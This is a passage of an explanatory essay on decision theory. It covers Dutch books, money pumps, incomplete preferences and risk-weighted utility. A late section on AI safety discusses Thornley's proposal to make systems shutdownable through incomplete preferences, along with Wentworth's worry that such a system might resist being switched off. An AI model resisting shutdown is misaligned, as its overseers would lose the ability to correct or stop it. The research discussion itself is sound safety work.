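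| | Forecast predicts rain | Forecast doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | −$0.80 + $0.60 = −$0.20 | $0 |
| Second ticket | $0.20 − $0.10 = +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

She loses $0.10 either way. If she planned to move to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argued from expected accuracy instead of bets. Before the forecast, the gardener can calculate how inaccurate she expects each plan to be. Her credence is 0.4 that the forecast will predict rain and be right, and 0.1 that it will predict rain and be wrong. If she plans to have a credence of 0.6 in rain after a forecast of rain, this case adds 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.10 to her expected penalty. If she plans on 0.8, it adds 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.08, the lowest possible amount. Greaves and Wallace proved that, for any strictly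 proper measure of accuracy, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are the ones that conditionalize.

This argument assumes that she should maximise an expectation, so it can't persuade someone who doubts expected utility theory. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that a different plan is best under a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, need only dominance. They add the inaccuracy of the agent's prior to the inaccuracy of the credences her plan gives her. If the plan doesn't conditionalize on the prior, some other prior and plan together have a lower total in every state. The problem is the mismatch between prior and plan, so the gardener could also fix it by keeping her plan and changing her prior.

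All of these arguments assume that the agent knows in advance what she might learn, and that the possibilities don't overlap. The Monty Hall problem shows what can go wrong when they do. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show that it's empty. Suppose he opens door 3. If she conditionalizes only on the fact that the prize isn't behind door 3, her credence in door 1 rises to 1/2. But if the prize is behind door 1, "not door 2" and "not door 3" are both true, and he could have shown her either. If she conditionalizes on his having opened door 3, and he chooses at random when he has a choice, her credence in door 1 stays at the correct 1/3. Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2016 that, in general, an agent whose evidence may be false or may overlap in this way maximises expected accuracy by planning to conditionalize on the fact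 that she received the evidence.

The arguments so far show that the gardener should plan to conditionalize, but they need an extra premise to show that she must follow the plan. Suppose she plans to adopt a credence of 0.8 if the forecast is rain, hears that forecast, and ends up at 0.6 instead. The bookmaker could not have prepared bets to exploit this, because he would have needed to know in advance which way she would depart from Bayes' rule. In the morning she expected 0.8 to be more accurate, but judged by her current credences, 0.6 has the highest expected accuracy.

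Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew tried to close the gap in 2010. They proposed that after receiving evidence, an agent should choose her new credences by expected accuracy, using her old credences but counting only the states the evidence leaves open. With a strictly proper measure, this gives the same result as conditionalizing. Pettigrew later gave up the argument, then returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument applies to the moment of updating, but it assumes that her old credences should still guide her. That seems right if she has only heard the forecast, but it is less clear if she has also noticed a mistake in how she arrived at those credences.

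In any case, a sure loss from bets made at different times is an unreliable sign of irrationality. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) discusses a related argument that people should trust their own future opinions. He considers someone who would feel sure after ten drinks that she could drive safely. If she knows she will have ten drinks tonight, a bookmaker can make a certain profit from her. While she is sober, he buys a ticket from her for a few cents that pays $1 if she can drive safely after the drinks. Once she has had them, he sells it back to her for nearly $1. Her sober opinion is still sensible, and she should avoid the loss by refusing to bet with him.

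### Every undominated rule fits some prior

Wald reached Bayesian methods by a route that doesn't begin with beliefs at all. He compared decision rules, which are plans that specify an act for each possible observation. The doctor deciding whether to treat her patient has four such rules for a single blood test. With the same utilities and the same test as before (90% sensitivity, 9% false positives), the rules have these expected utilities in each state:

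| Rule | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 80 | 90 |
| Treat if positive | 72 | 99.1 |
| Never treat | 0 | 100 |
| Treat if negative | 8 | 90.9 |

Treating only after a negative result is dominated, because treating only after a positive result does better whether or not the patient is ill, so it isn't best for any prior. None of the other three rules dominates another, and each is best for some range of prior probabilities of illness: never treating below about 1.2%, treating only after a positive result from there to about 53%, and always treating above that.

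This is an instance of a general result, the complete class theorem, which Wald proved in the 1940s. In the finite case, there are finitely many states and rules, and the agent may also pick a rule at random, for example by tossing a coin. Every undominated rule then maximises expected utility for some prior. Conversely, any rule that maximises expected utility for a prior giving every state positive probability is undominated.

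We can prove this geometrically by plotting each rule as a point, with its score for ill patients on one axis and its score for well patients on the other. Random mixtures of the rules fill in the polygon between the points. An undominated rule must lie on the polygon's upper right edge, since otherwise the agent could raise one score without lowering the other. We can then draw a straight line through that rule's point with the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior for which the rule is best.

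The theorem is powerful because it assumes so little. Even a statistician who has never thought about priors can't do better than a Bayesian in every state. But the theorem averages over the test's errors, so it assumes expected utility for known chances. Like Bayes' rule, it also doesn't determine which prior to use. A doctor who starts at 60% and treats everyone is not dominated, and neither is one who starts at 1% and treats nobody.

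The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a prior. Treating after a positive result is best for a wide range of priors, and a clinic could do it out of habit without holding any of them. Minimax rules, which aim for the best worst case, can also match a Bayesian's choices. Here the minimax rule is always to treat, since that guarantees at least 80. A doctor could follow it with no opinion about how common the disease is, and she would act just like a Bayesian whose prior was above 53%.

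She runs into trouble, however, if she applies minimax to each decision separately. Suppose she is also offered a choice between 4 units of utility for certain and a gamble that gives 10 if the patient is ill and nothing otherwise. Using minimax, she takes the 4, which is best only if the probability of illness is at most 40%. No single prior fits both this choice and her choice about treatment. If the utilities simply add up, she gets 84 if the patient is ill and 94 if he is well. She would have got 86 and 94.55 if she had taken the gamble and tossed a coin to decide between always treating and treating after a positive result. So she has a reason to make her decisions fit one prior when she considers them together. She can do this by applying minimax to both decisions at once, without regarding that prior as a description of her beliefs.

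### Coherent and deluded

*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He fails his exams and updates by Bayes' rule. Since he gave zero probability to being less than supremely gifted, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, yet most people would call him delusional. The paper argues that consistency is a better standard for tastes than for beliefs. Someone can rationally like or dislike the smell of tobacco, but it is irrational to believe that smoking is harmless.

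Forbidding credences of 0 and 1 in anything evidence could bear on would solve this problem only in some cases. Suppose the student starts at 99.9% instead, and accepts that an ordinary student is 20 times as likely as a great one to fail an exam. After one failure he is still 98% sure of his greatness, but after three independent failures his credence is about 11%. He could also think, however, that examiners misunderstand great students and fail them just as often as ordinary ones. Then no number of failures would change his mind, even though he started with some doubt and conditionalized every time. The laws of probability restrict that opinion no more than they restrict his prior, and what else could restrict a prior is a separate dispute.

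The accuracy argument doesn't rule out his beliefs either. If he is certain of his greatness and wrong, his penalty for the two claims, that he is great and that he isn't, is 1 + 1 = 2, the worst possible score. The incoherent gardener's penalty was never more than 0.61. But no other credences dominate his, because his penalty is zero if he really is one of the best economists in the world.

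## Can an agent that does not maximise expected utility be exploited?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves her worse off than when she began. It exploits her preferences, whereas a Dutch book exploits her credences. If breaking any of the expected utility axioms exposed her to a money pump, she would have a reason to obey them that the representation theorems don't give. Gustafsson (2022) tries to provide this reason for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

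### Going round in a circle

A car buyer with circular preferences likes car B better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. Suppose she owns A and would pay $20 each time to swap her car for one she likes better. A dealer swaps her A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging $20 each time. She now has the car she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

If she knows which offers are coming, she can avoid this by thinking ahead. She would accept the last trade, so taking C would lead her back to A with $60 gone. She would rather stop at B, so she refuses C. She still buys B for $20, because she prefers that to keeping A.

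But foresight doesn't protect her from a different set of offers, which comes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dealer announces three offers in advance and will leave as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for C.
3. Swap A for B.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take B because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would be choosing between C and B, and would take C. So at the first offer she is choosing between C and A less $20. She prefers A less $20, so she pays $20 to keep a car she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Earlier pumps against agents with foresight relied on the assumption that the agent would still trust her own judgement after making an irrational choice. This pump doesn't need that assumption, because the bargaining ends as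 soon as she makes the choice her reasoning recommends. Gustafsson increases her loss to over $1 million by adding more rounds.

### Mixing in a chance of nothing

A similar scheme works against some agents that violate independence. Suppose a saver prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option.

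The saver holds a ticket for a lottery with two draws. She has a 25% chance of getting through the first draw and then an 80% chance of winning $4,000, so her overall chance of winning is 20%. A dealer tells her that if she gets through the first draw, he will offer her $3,000 for the ticket. He won't make the offer if she pays him $1 now.

```
Pay $1 now to stop the later offer?
├─ Yes: 20% chance of $4,000, less $1
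└─ No: first draw
       ├─ 75%: nothing
       └─ 25%: sell the ticket for $3,000?
               ├─ Yes: $3,000
               └─ No: 80% chance of $4,000
```

She knows that she would sell if she survived the first draw, so not paying would leave her with a 25% chance of $3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, even at a cost of $1, so she pays. But if she had refused both offers, she would have had the same lottery and been $1 richer however the draws turned out.

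This pump works only if the agent's preference reverses. An agent also violates independence if she prefers one option to another but is indifferent once both are mixed with a third. To show that she is irrational, Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity, which he defends with separate pumps.

For continuity, he offers only something close to a money pump. Someone who wouldn't accept even the smallest risk of death for $10 would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, or a chance a million times smaller. A dealer who could remove the risk would collect the $5 while giving her almost nothing in return. But she would still get a slightly lower chance of death, so her loss isn't certain.

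Critics object that money-pump arguments would also count against expected utility maximisation, because an infinite series of offers can be used to exploit someone who follows it. Suppose someone gives an expected utility maximiser $1 for every trade she accepts, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops. Each trade seems worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because she would then foresee the fee and refuse the first. Wherever she stops, she could have gained another dollar by accepting one more trade, but she need not pay for something she already had.

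### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can avoid money pumps by resolute choice, which means making a plan and carrying it out even when she would otherwise choose differently. The saver could plan to refuse both of the dealer's offers, and she would keep her dollar if she carried out the plan.

The plan has a drawback if she survives the first draw. She then has to turn down the dealer's offer of $3,000, even though she prefers it to an 80% chance of $4,000. David Gauthier, another philosopher, defended such choices on the grounds that carrying out the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant after the first draw, because her alternative is now $3,000, which she prefers to carrying out the plan.

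Her other ways of being resolute have drawbacks too. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she gives up the ones she was trying to defend. If she signs a contract that stops her from selling, she uses an option that the original problem didn't include, and a lawyer might charge more than $1 to draw it up. She could instead care about keeping to her plans, so that $3,000 gained by breaking one is worth less to her, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for it have gone. He admits that this judgement goes beyond a purely formal theory, as Broome's rule about outcomes did.

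Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open to an agent should affect her choice. Resolute choosers reject this assumption, so the pump alone can't refute them. In decision trees like the saver's, an expected utility maximiser doesn't need self-discipline, because she will still want to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. But someone who values certainty enough to violate independence could reasonably accept the need for some self-discipline, especially when it saves her money.

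### A piano and a boat

Completeness matters most to Gustafsson's project, because his defence of the other axioms relies on it. An agent's preferences are incomplete if she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman owns her late mother's piano, and her neighbour owns a small sailing boat. She can't say which she would rather have, and adding $100 to either wouldn't change that. If she were indifferent, adding even $1 to one would make her prefer it.

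The neighbour offers her the boat for the piano and $100. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers to swap the piano back for the boat but keep the $100, and again she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the piano she started with and $100 less.

Her preferences don't force her into this loss. She could stop once she has the boat, leaving the neighbour with a piano he might not want. She can also follow a policy that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2023, which is never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. When she took the boat, she turned down the piano with $100. The piano alone is worse than that, so she keeps the boat.

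The policy never makes her choose against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose it ruled out X and left her with Y, although she preferred X. Then X would have to be worse than something she had turned down and, by transitivity, so would Y. Every option ahead of her would have been worse than one she already had, and she would have foreseen this and chosen differently earlier.

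Following the policy without foresight can leave an agent worse off. A commenter on the blog post *Let’s look for coherence theorems* imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor and then, following the policy, refuses all the later ones because they are worse. She might have been happier married to one of them than alone.

Gustafsson objects to the policy itself. Once the piano owner has the boat, the piano with $100 is no longer available, and he sees nothing irrational in taking the piano alone. He thinks her mistake was the first trade, which could lead to a loss and offered nothing she preferred. But a dealer can exploit this kind of caution. Suppose the neighbour announces four offers and will leave when she accepts one:

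1. Pay $1 and keep the piano.
2. Pay $2 and keep the piano.
3. Swap the piano for the boat.
4. Swap the piano for the boat and pay $1.

She might accept or refuse the last offer. At the third offer she cautiously takes the boat, because refusing could leave her with the boat and $1 less. She might accept or refuse the second. At the first she therefore pays $1, because refusing could lead her to pay $2 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers. She pays even though she could have kept the piano for free.

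Thornley's policy protects her here too. If she has refused the free swap, she won't pay $1 for the same swap, so she keeps the piano. If she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. So if she refuses the first offer, she ends up with the piano or the boat for free, and she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow their plans unless they preferred not to, but he denies that rationality requires this. The piano owner can do without such a requirement as long as she is free to follow the policy and can trust herself to do so. Gustafsson means his case for caution to apply even if she is certain what she will do later, which is hard to accept when her certainty is justified. She also gives up less than the resolute saver, who had to refuse money she preferred to take.

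The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades. They argue that such an agent could do better, even by its original preferences, if it committed to more complete ones.

The piano owner could lose out by never trading. Suppose the neighbour will offer her the boat for her piano, and then offer to return the piano with $100 in exchange for the boat. If she accepts only what she prefers to what she has, she refuses the boat and never gets the $100. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a short-sighted rule, which refuses any trade that looks worse on even one of the agent's rankings. If the owner looks ahead, she will take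 the boat, because keeping the piano is worse than ending up with the piano and $100. She may then keep the boat or trade it back for the piano and $100, and she doesn't prefer any of her other options to either result.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with a proof. Petersen's agent takes the plans it finds acceptable now, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage, and picks any of the rest. This agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even when it is uncertain about the state of the world. It also never has to choose against its preferences.

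### Do the gaps close?

After the piano owner has turned down the piano with $100, she will refuse to trade the boat for the piano alone or for the piano with $50. Someone who saw only these refusals might conclude that she prefers the boat. If every trade settled how she chooses between another pair of options, she might eventually behave just like someone with complete preferences, a possibility Petersen calls trammelling.

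Petersen argues that gaps in an agent's preferences, where it can't compare two options, don't close when the agent can foresee its options. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. If new options appear unexpectedly, some gaps can close, but Petersen proved a limit on how many, at least when chance plays no part. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups, its choice among the best options from each group always remains open.

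This limit may not apply to the piano owner. An extra $100 doesn't settle her choice, but an extra $10,000 probably would. If so, she can compare the piano with the piano plus $10,000, and the piano plus $10,000 with the boat, but not the piano with the boat. Her options then don't fall into separate groups, so the proof doesn't cover her.

Wentworth raised a different objection in a comment on Petersen's post. He argued that if an agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences, the trammelling has simply happened at the start. Petersen answered that the agent's initial freedom still matters, because it shows which options the agent has no preference between. Wentworth is right that someone who arrives after the mule has set off could model it as a utility maximiser that likes hay. But that model would poorly predict what the mule would do if it started again, or whether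 it would give something up for a better chance of hay.

### The missing theorems

Thornley proposed his policy as part of a wider criticism of writing on AI safety. Writers in the field had claimed for years that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be expected utility maximisers. Thornley answered that no theorem proves the claim about dominated strategies.

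The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain credences but not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already compare every outcome. The doctor could apply it to her four rules for the blood test only because she had given each outcome a utility. Money pumps connect violating the axioms with losses, but they are arguments with disputable premises, not theorems.

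Many readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They used the term for any proof that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid a corresponding kind of self-defeating behaviour, which includes the Dutch book theorem. Thornley replied that people could use the term as they liked, but theorems in this broader sense wouldn't support the prediction about AI. He is right about this, and the prediction was the reason the theorems mattered.

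Some readers thought the missing theorem followed easily from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* tested this by stating the precise conjecture that, in games with unlimited turns, any undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some prior and some utilities that fit the player's preferences.

The post gives a counterexample. A player can either refuse to play and get nothing, or name a whole number. She loses if her number matches a secret number chosen in advance, and wins otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she names might be the secret one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility for any prior. Her credences in infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some must be extremely improbable. Even if losing means death and winning means a biscuit, she can name a number so improbable that playing has higher expected utility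 than refusing.

The counterexample needs infinitely many numbers. According to the post, the conjecture follows from the complete class theorem when only the player's first move affects the outcome. The post does not settle whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns, which might reduce to games with one move.

One commenter thought dominance was too weak a test, since an agent that refuses every bet it could lose is never dominated but gives up a lot of easy money. This is a good reason not to treat immunity to exploitation as a sign of competence. But we can't repair the conjecture by requiring the agent to accept bets at good odds because, as the post's author replied, the theorem was supposed to establish that the agent assigns odds to events in the first place.

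### Would AI systems need to avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales asked in 2023 whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation. An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone offers it the right trades in the right order. Gustafsson can set this aside because he is arguing about rationality. He assumes that preferences that would force an agent into a foolish loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Predictions about AI can't rely on that assumption. Developers would probably fix a trading program that lost money every day by trading in circles, but they might never notice circular preferences among options the program never encounters. They might also tolerate small, rare losses if fixing the program cost more.

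In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they remain both useful and easy to shut down. A system that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to be switched off has a reason to make that happen. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes a system that has preferences among short runs and among long runs, but none between a short run and a long one. No single utility function can represent these preferences. The hope is that the system won't spend effort on changing when it is switched off, just as the piano owner wouldn't pay to get one of her two options rather than the other. Wentworth's objection is more serious here. If the system chooses a plan in which it keeps running and then treats that plan as settled, it might resist anyone who tries to switch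 it off.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine gaps in people's preferences in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes her preferences are complete will then treat her as partly irrational. In the paper's model, a system always leaves the final decision to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the system reliably defers to her only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

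For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. Their system ranks obeying an instruction to shut down above any amount of success at its task. Gustafsson's argument against violating continuity implies that such a system would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

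## Is it irrational to be cautious in ways expected utility forbids?

The saver who valued certainty enough to violate independence could escape a money pump by keeping to a plan, but that doesn't show that her preferences were reasonable in the first place. Maurice Allais gave the best-known example of such preferences in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and each of four lotteries pays a prize that depends on the number:

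| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The agent chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D. Many people choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They then choose D because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance, and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

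No expected utility maximiser can make both choices. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring A to B requires U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m). Preferring D to C requires the opposite inequality. In the table, A and C differ only in the first column, as do B and D. Under the sure-thing principle, the agent should ignore that column when choosing between A and B, or between C and D, because both options pay the same there.

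A defender of expected utility can sometimes account for these choices by including regret in the outcomes. Winning nothing may hurt more after turning down a sure million than in a lottery the agent would probably have lost anyway. If she expects this regret, it is part of the outcome, and her choices are consistent with expected utility. The harder case is someone who expects no regret and prefers the sure million simply because it is safer.

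### Weighting the improvements

Expected utility theory can explain caution about money only by the shape of the utility function. If someone prefers $50 to a coin flip for $100, the theory implies that they get more utility from the first $50 than from the second. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes two people who make this choice. The explanation fits Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. It doesn't fit Bob, who would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of getting something.

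Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility theory. It adds a risk function, r, which turns each probability into a weight. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then add each improvement over that outcome, multiplied by the weight for the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

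If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², every probability between 0 and 1 gets a weight smaller than itself, so possible improvements count for less and the agent is cautious. If Bob uses this function and his utility equals dollars, he values the coin flip at 0.5² × 100 = $25.

Now suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| Lottery | Risk-weighted calculation | REU | Expected utility |
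|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's subjects do. Giving up the prize on ticket 100 lowers her chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99% in the first choice, which reduces the option's value by 0.0199. In the second choice, it lowers the chance from 11% to 10%, which reduces the value by 0.0021. The chance of $5 million instead of $1 million adds 0.01 in both choices, which is less than the first loss but more than the second. With this risk function, the pattern appears whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

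Buchak argues that these choices are rational because utilities and probabilities don't fully determine what an agent should choose. Utilities represent how much she wants each outcome, and probabilities represent how likely each act is to produce it. She must still decide how readily to give up a guarantee of something good for a chance of something better, and two people who agree on every utility and probability could decide this differently. Expected utility theory requires them both to go by the average. The average is a good guide to the total result of many similar gambles, but Allais's agent gambles only once and will never receive the average.

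Explaining all caution by the shape of the utility function also has an odd consequence. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she is, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. To explain the first refusal, each extra dollar must be worth noticeably less to her than the one before, and over thousands of dollars the decline compounds until further gains are worth almost nothing. Buchak's agent, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, refuses the small bet but accepts the large one once the gain exceeds $3,000. A defender of expected utility could reply that the mistake is to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth.

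The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to build the risk function into utility by letting an outcome's value depend on the gamble it belongs to. This keeps the expected utility formula, but Buchak objects in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the new values don't correspond to anything the agent recognisably wants. In her example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now scores lowest.

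### Refusing to look

Buchak's agent can have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between A and B now, or first find out whether the drawn ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, both lotteries pay $1 million. If it isn't, she must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1, so she would gamble. Looking first therefore amounts to choosing B, which she values at 0.9901. Choosing now gives her A, which is worth 1, so she would rather not look and would even pay a small fee to avoid it.

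Good's theorem shows that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information. Whatever she finds, the best act given that finding is at least as good as the act she would have chosen without looking. Her expected utility from looking is the average over the possible findings, so looking can't lower it. The proof fails for Buchak's agent because the risk-weighted value of a plan isn't an average of its values after each finding.

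The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rejects it as a general claim and examines what its proof presupposes. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing this. The theorem also requires that the agent expect to use the information well. A teacher who suspects that students' names would bias her marks has a good reason not to look at them before grading. The agent with the lottery tickets can't give this reason for refusing information, because she trusts it and would update on it correctly.

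Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by the standards we use to judge beliefs. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject that kind of caution.

The agent could instead look and then keep to A whatever she learns. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows if an agent always carries out her plans and always chooses by considering only what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that defends Allais's choices, proposes keeping the first condition and dropping the second, which is the resolute choice that protected the saver. It makes looking harmless, but it has the same drawback, since the agent may have to turn down a gamble she now prefers.

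Buchak has argued that a cautious agent can be rational either in this way or by predicting her later choices and planning around them. Briggs disputes the second option. The ticket example supports Briggs, because predicting that she will gamble leads the agent to pay for ignorance.

### Many gambles

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. An expected utility maximiser can't have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Buchak's theory allows both. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calculates what these bets are worth to an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. One bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25, while a hundred together are worth about $4,005,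 not far below their expected return of $5,000.

Thoma uses this apparent success against the theory. Two of the bets together are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9, so the agent's reluctance disappears once she considers just three bets as a group. People make risky choices with modest stakes all their lives. If she regards today's bet as one of hundreds, she should accept it, and she will choose much as an expected utility maximiser would. If she may consider each bet alone, she will refuse a long series of bets that she would accept as a package. The theory's advice then depends on how she groups her choices.

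Buchak can't easily tell her to consider each bet alone, because Buchak's answer to another objection relies on people considering bets together. Suppose Jacob also has r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. He would pay at most $0.09 for a ticket with a 30% chance of paying $1, but would want at least $0.51 to sell one. If one bookmaker sold these tickets for $0.10 and another bought them for $0.50, Jacob would refuse each offer by itself and miss a guaranteed profit of $0.40. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that if he knows both offers are coming, he will compare whole plans and buy the ticket in order to sell it. If he doesn't know, he misses the profit through ignorance, which isn't irrational. But the same foresight would lead him to take Samuelson's bet whenever he expects more like it.

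Special caution can still matter for risks that are too large or too rare to average out, such as staking a house on a new business. But its role is much smaller than the examples of everyday caution suggest.

Even Allais's choices may not fall within it. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that a million dollars is not a final outcome, since the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Expected utility theory lets us replace these possibilities with their average. In Buchak's theory, that replacement can change the answer, so she agrees that an agent must apply the theory to final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg therefore spread the utility of each prize over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is now worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the agent prefers B to A. She still prefers D to C, so she makes the same choices as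 an expected utility maximiser.

The Allais pattern returns if the standard deviation is only 0.1 and the agent is slightly more cautious. But she must then believe there is less than a one in a hundred billion trillion chance that the million will leave her no better off than she expects to be without it. Making her much more cautious isn't an attractive solution either, because with r(p) = p² she already refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

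One of Buchak's two replies is that the curves should be lopsided. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so most of the probability is near a high value, with a long tail of worse lives below it. With such curves, and a utility of 1.3 instead of 2 for $5 million, she recovers Allais's pattern using r(p) = p². But these curves still imply only about a one in three million chance that a life with the $1 million turns out no better than the agent would expect without it. That is hard to believe, since a serious illness could cancel out the benefit of the money.

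Her other reply is that Allais's choices are a thought experiment. People who answer it set aside what might happen after they win, just as people asked about a runaway trolley aren't supposed to suggest jumping in front of it. Their reasoning is correct for the imagined case, and it reveals a consideration that expected utility theory leaves out. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it gives little guidance to real agents, who always have other risks to consider.

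### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected utility theory can also seem to require too much risk-taking. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average prize (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, and so on), so the average is infinite, yet nobody would give up everything they own to play.

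If we average utilities instead, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, and each doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility, the game is worth only $4. But if the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, their utilities double each time and the expected utility is infinite. Buchak's formula has the same problem when utilities grow faster. With r(p) = p², a game whose utilities double (2, 4, 8 and so on) is worth 3, but one whose utilities quadruple has infinite value.

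Some gambles have no expected value, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, gains alternate with losses, and both grow so fast that the total depends on the order in which we add them up. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the future supports a probability distribution with a similar problem. He proposes a way to extend expected value theory to cover it, and also argues for risk aversion in moral decisions.

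The same worry arises without infinite sums. Suppose a woman is certain to live ten more good years. She may swap this for a 99.9% chance of 100 good years, with immediate death otherwise. She can keep swapping, each time multiplying the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal. But after 10,000 swaps, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once.

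Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory has an uncomfortable implication for a series like this. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something sufficiently good. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which no gain is large enough to justify a slight increase in risk. A theory violates transitivity if it ranks every swap as an improvement but not the whole series.

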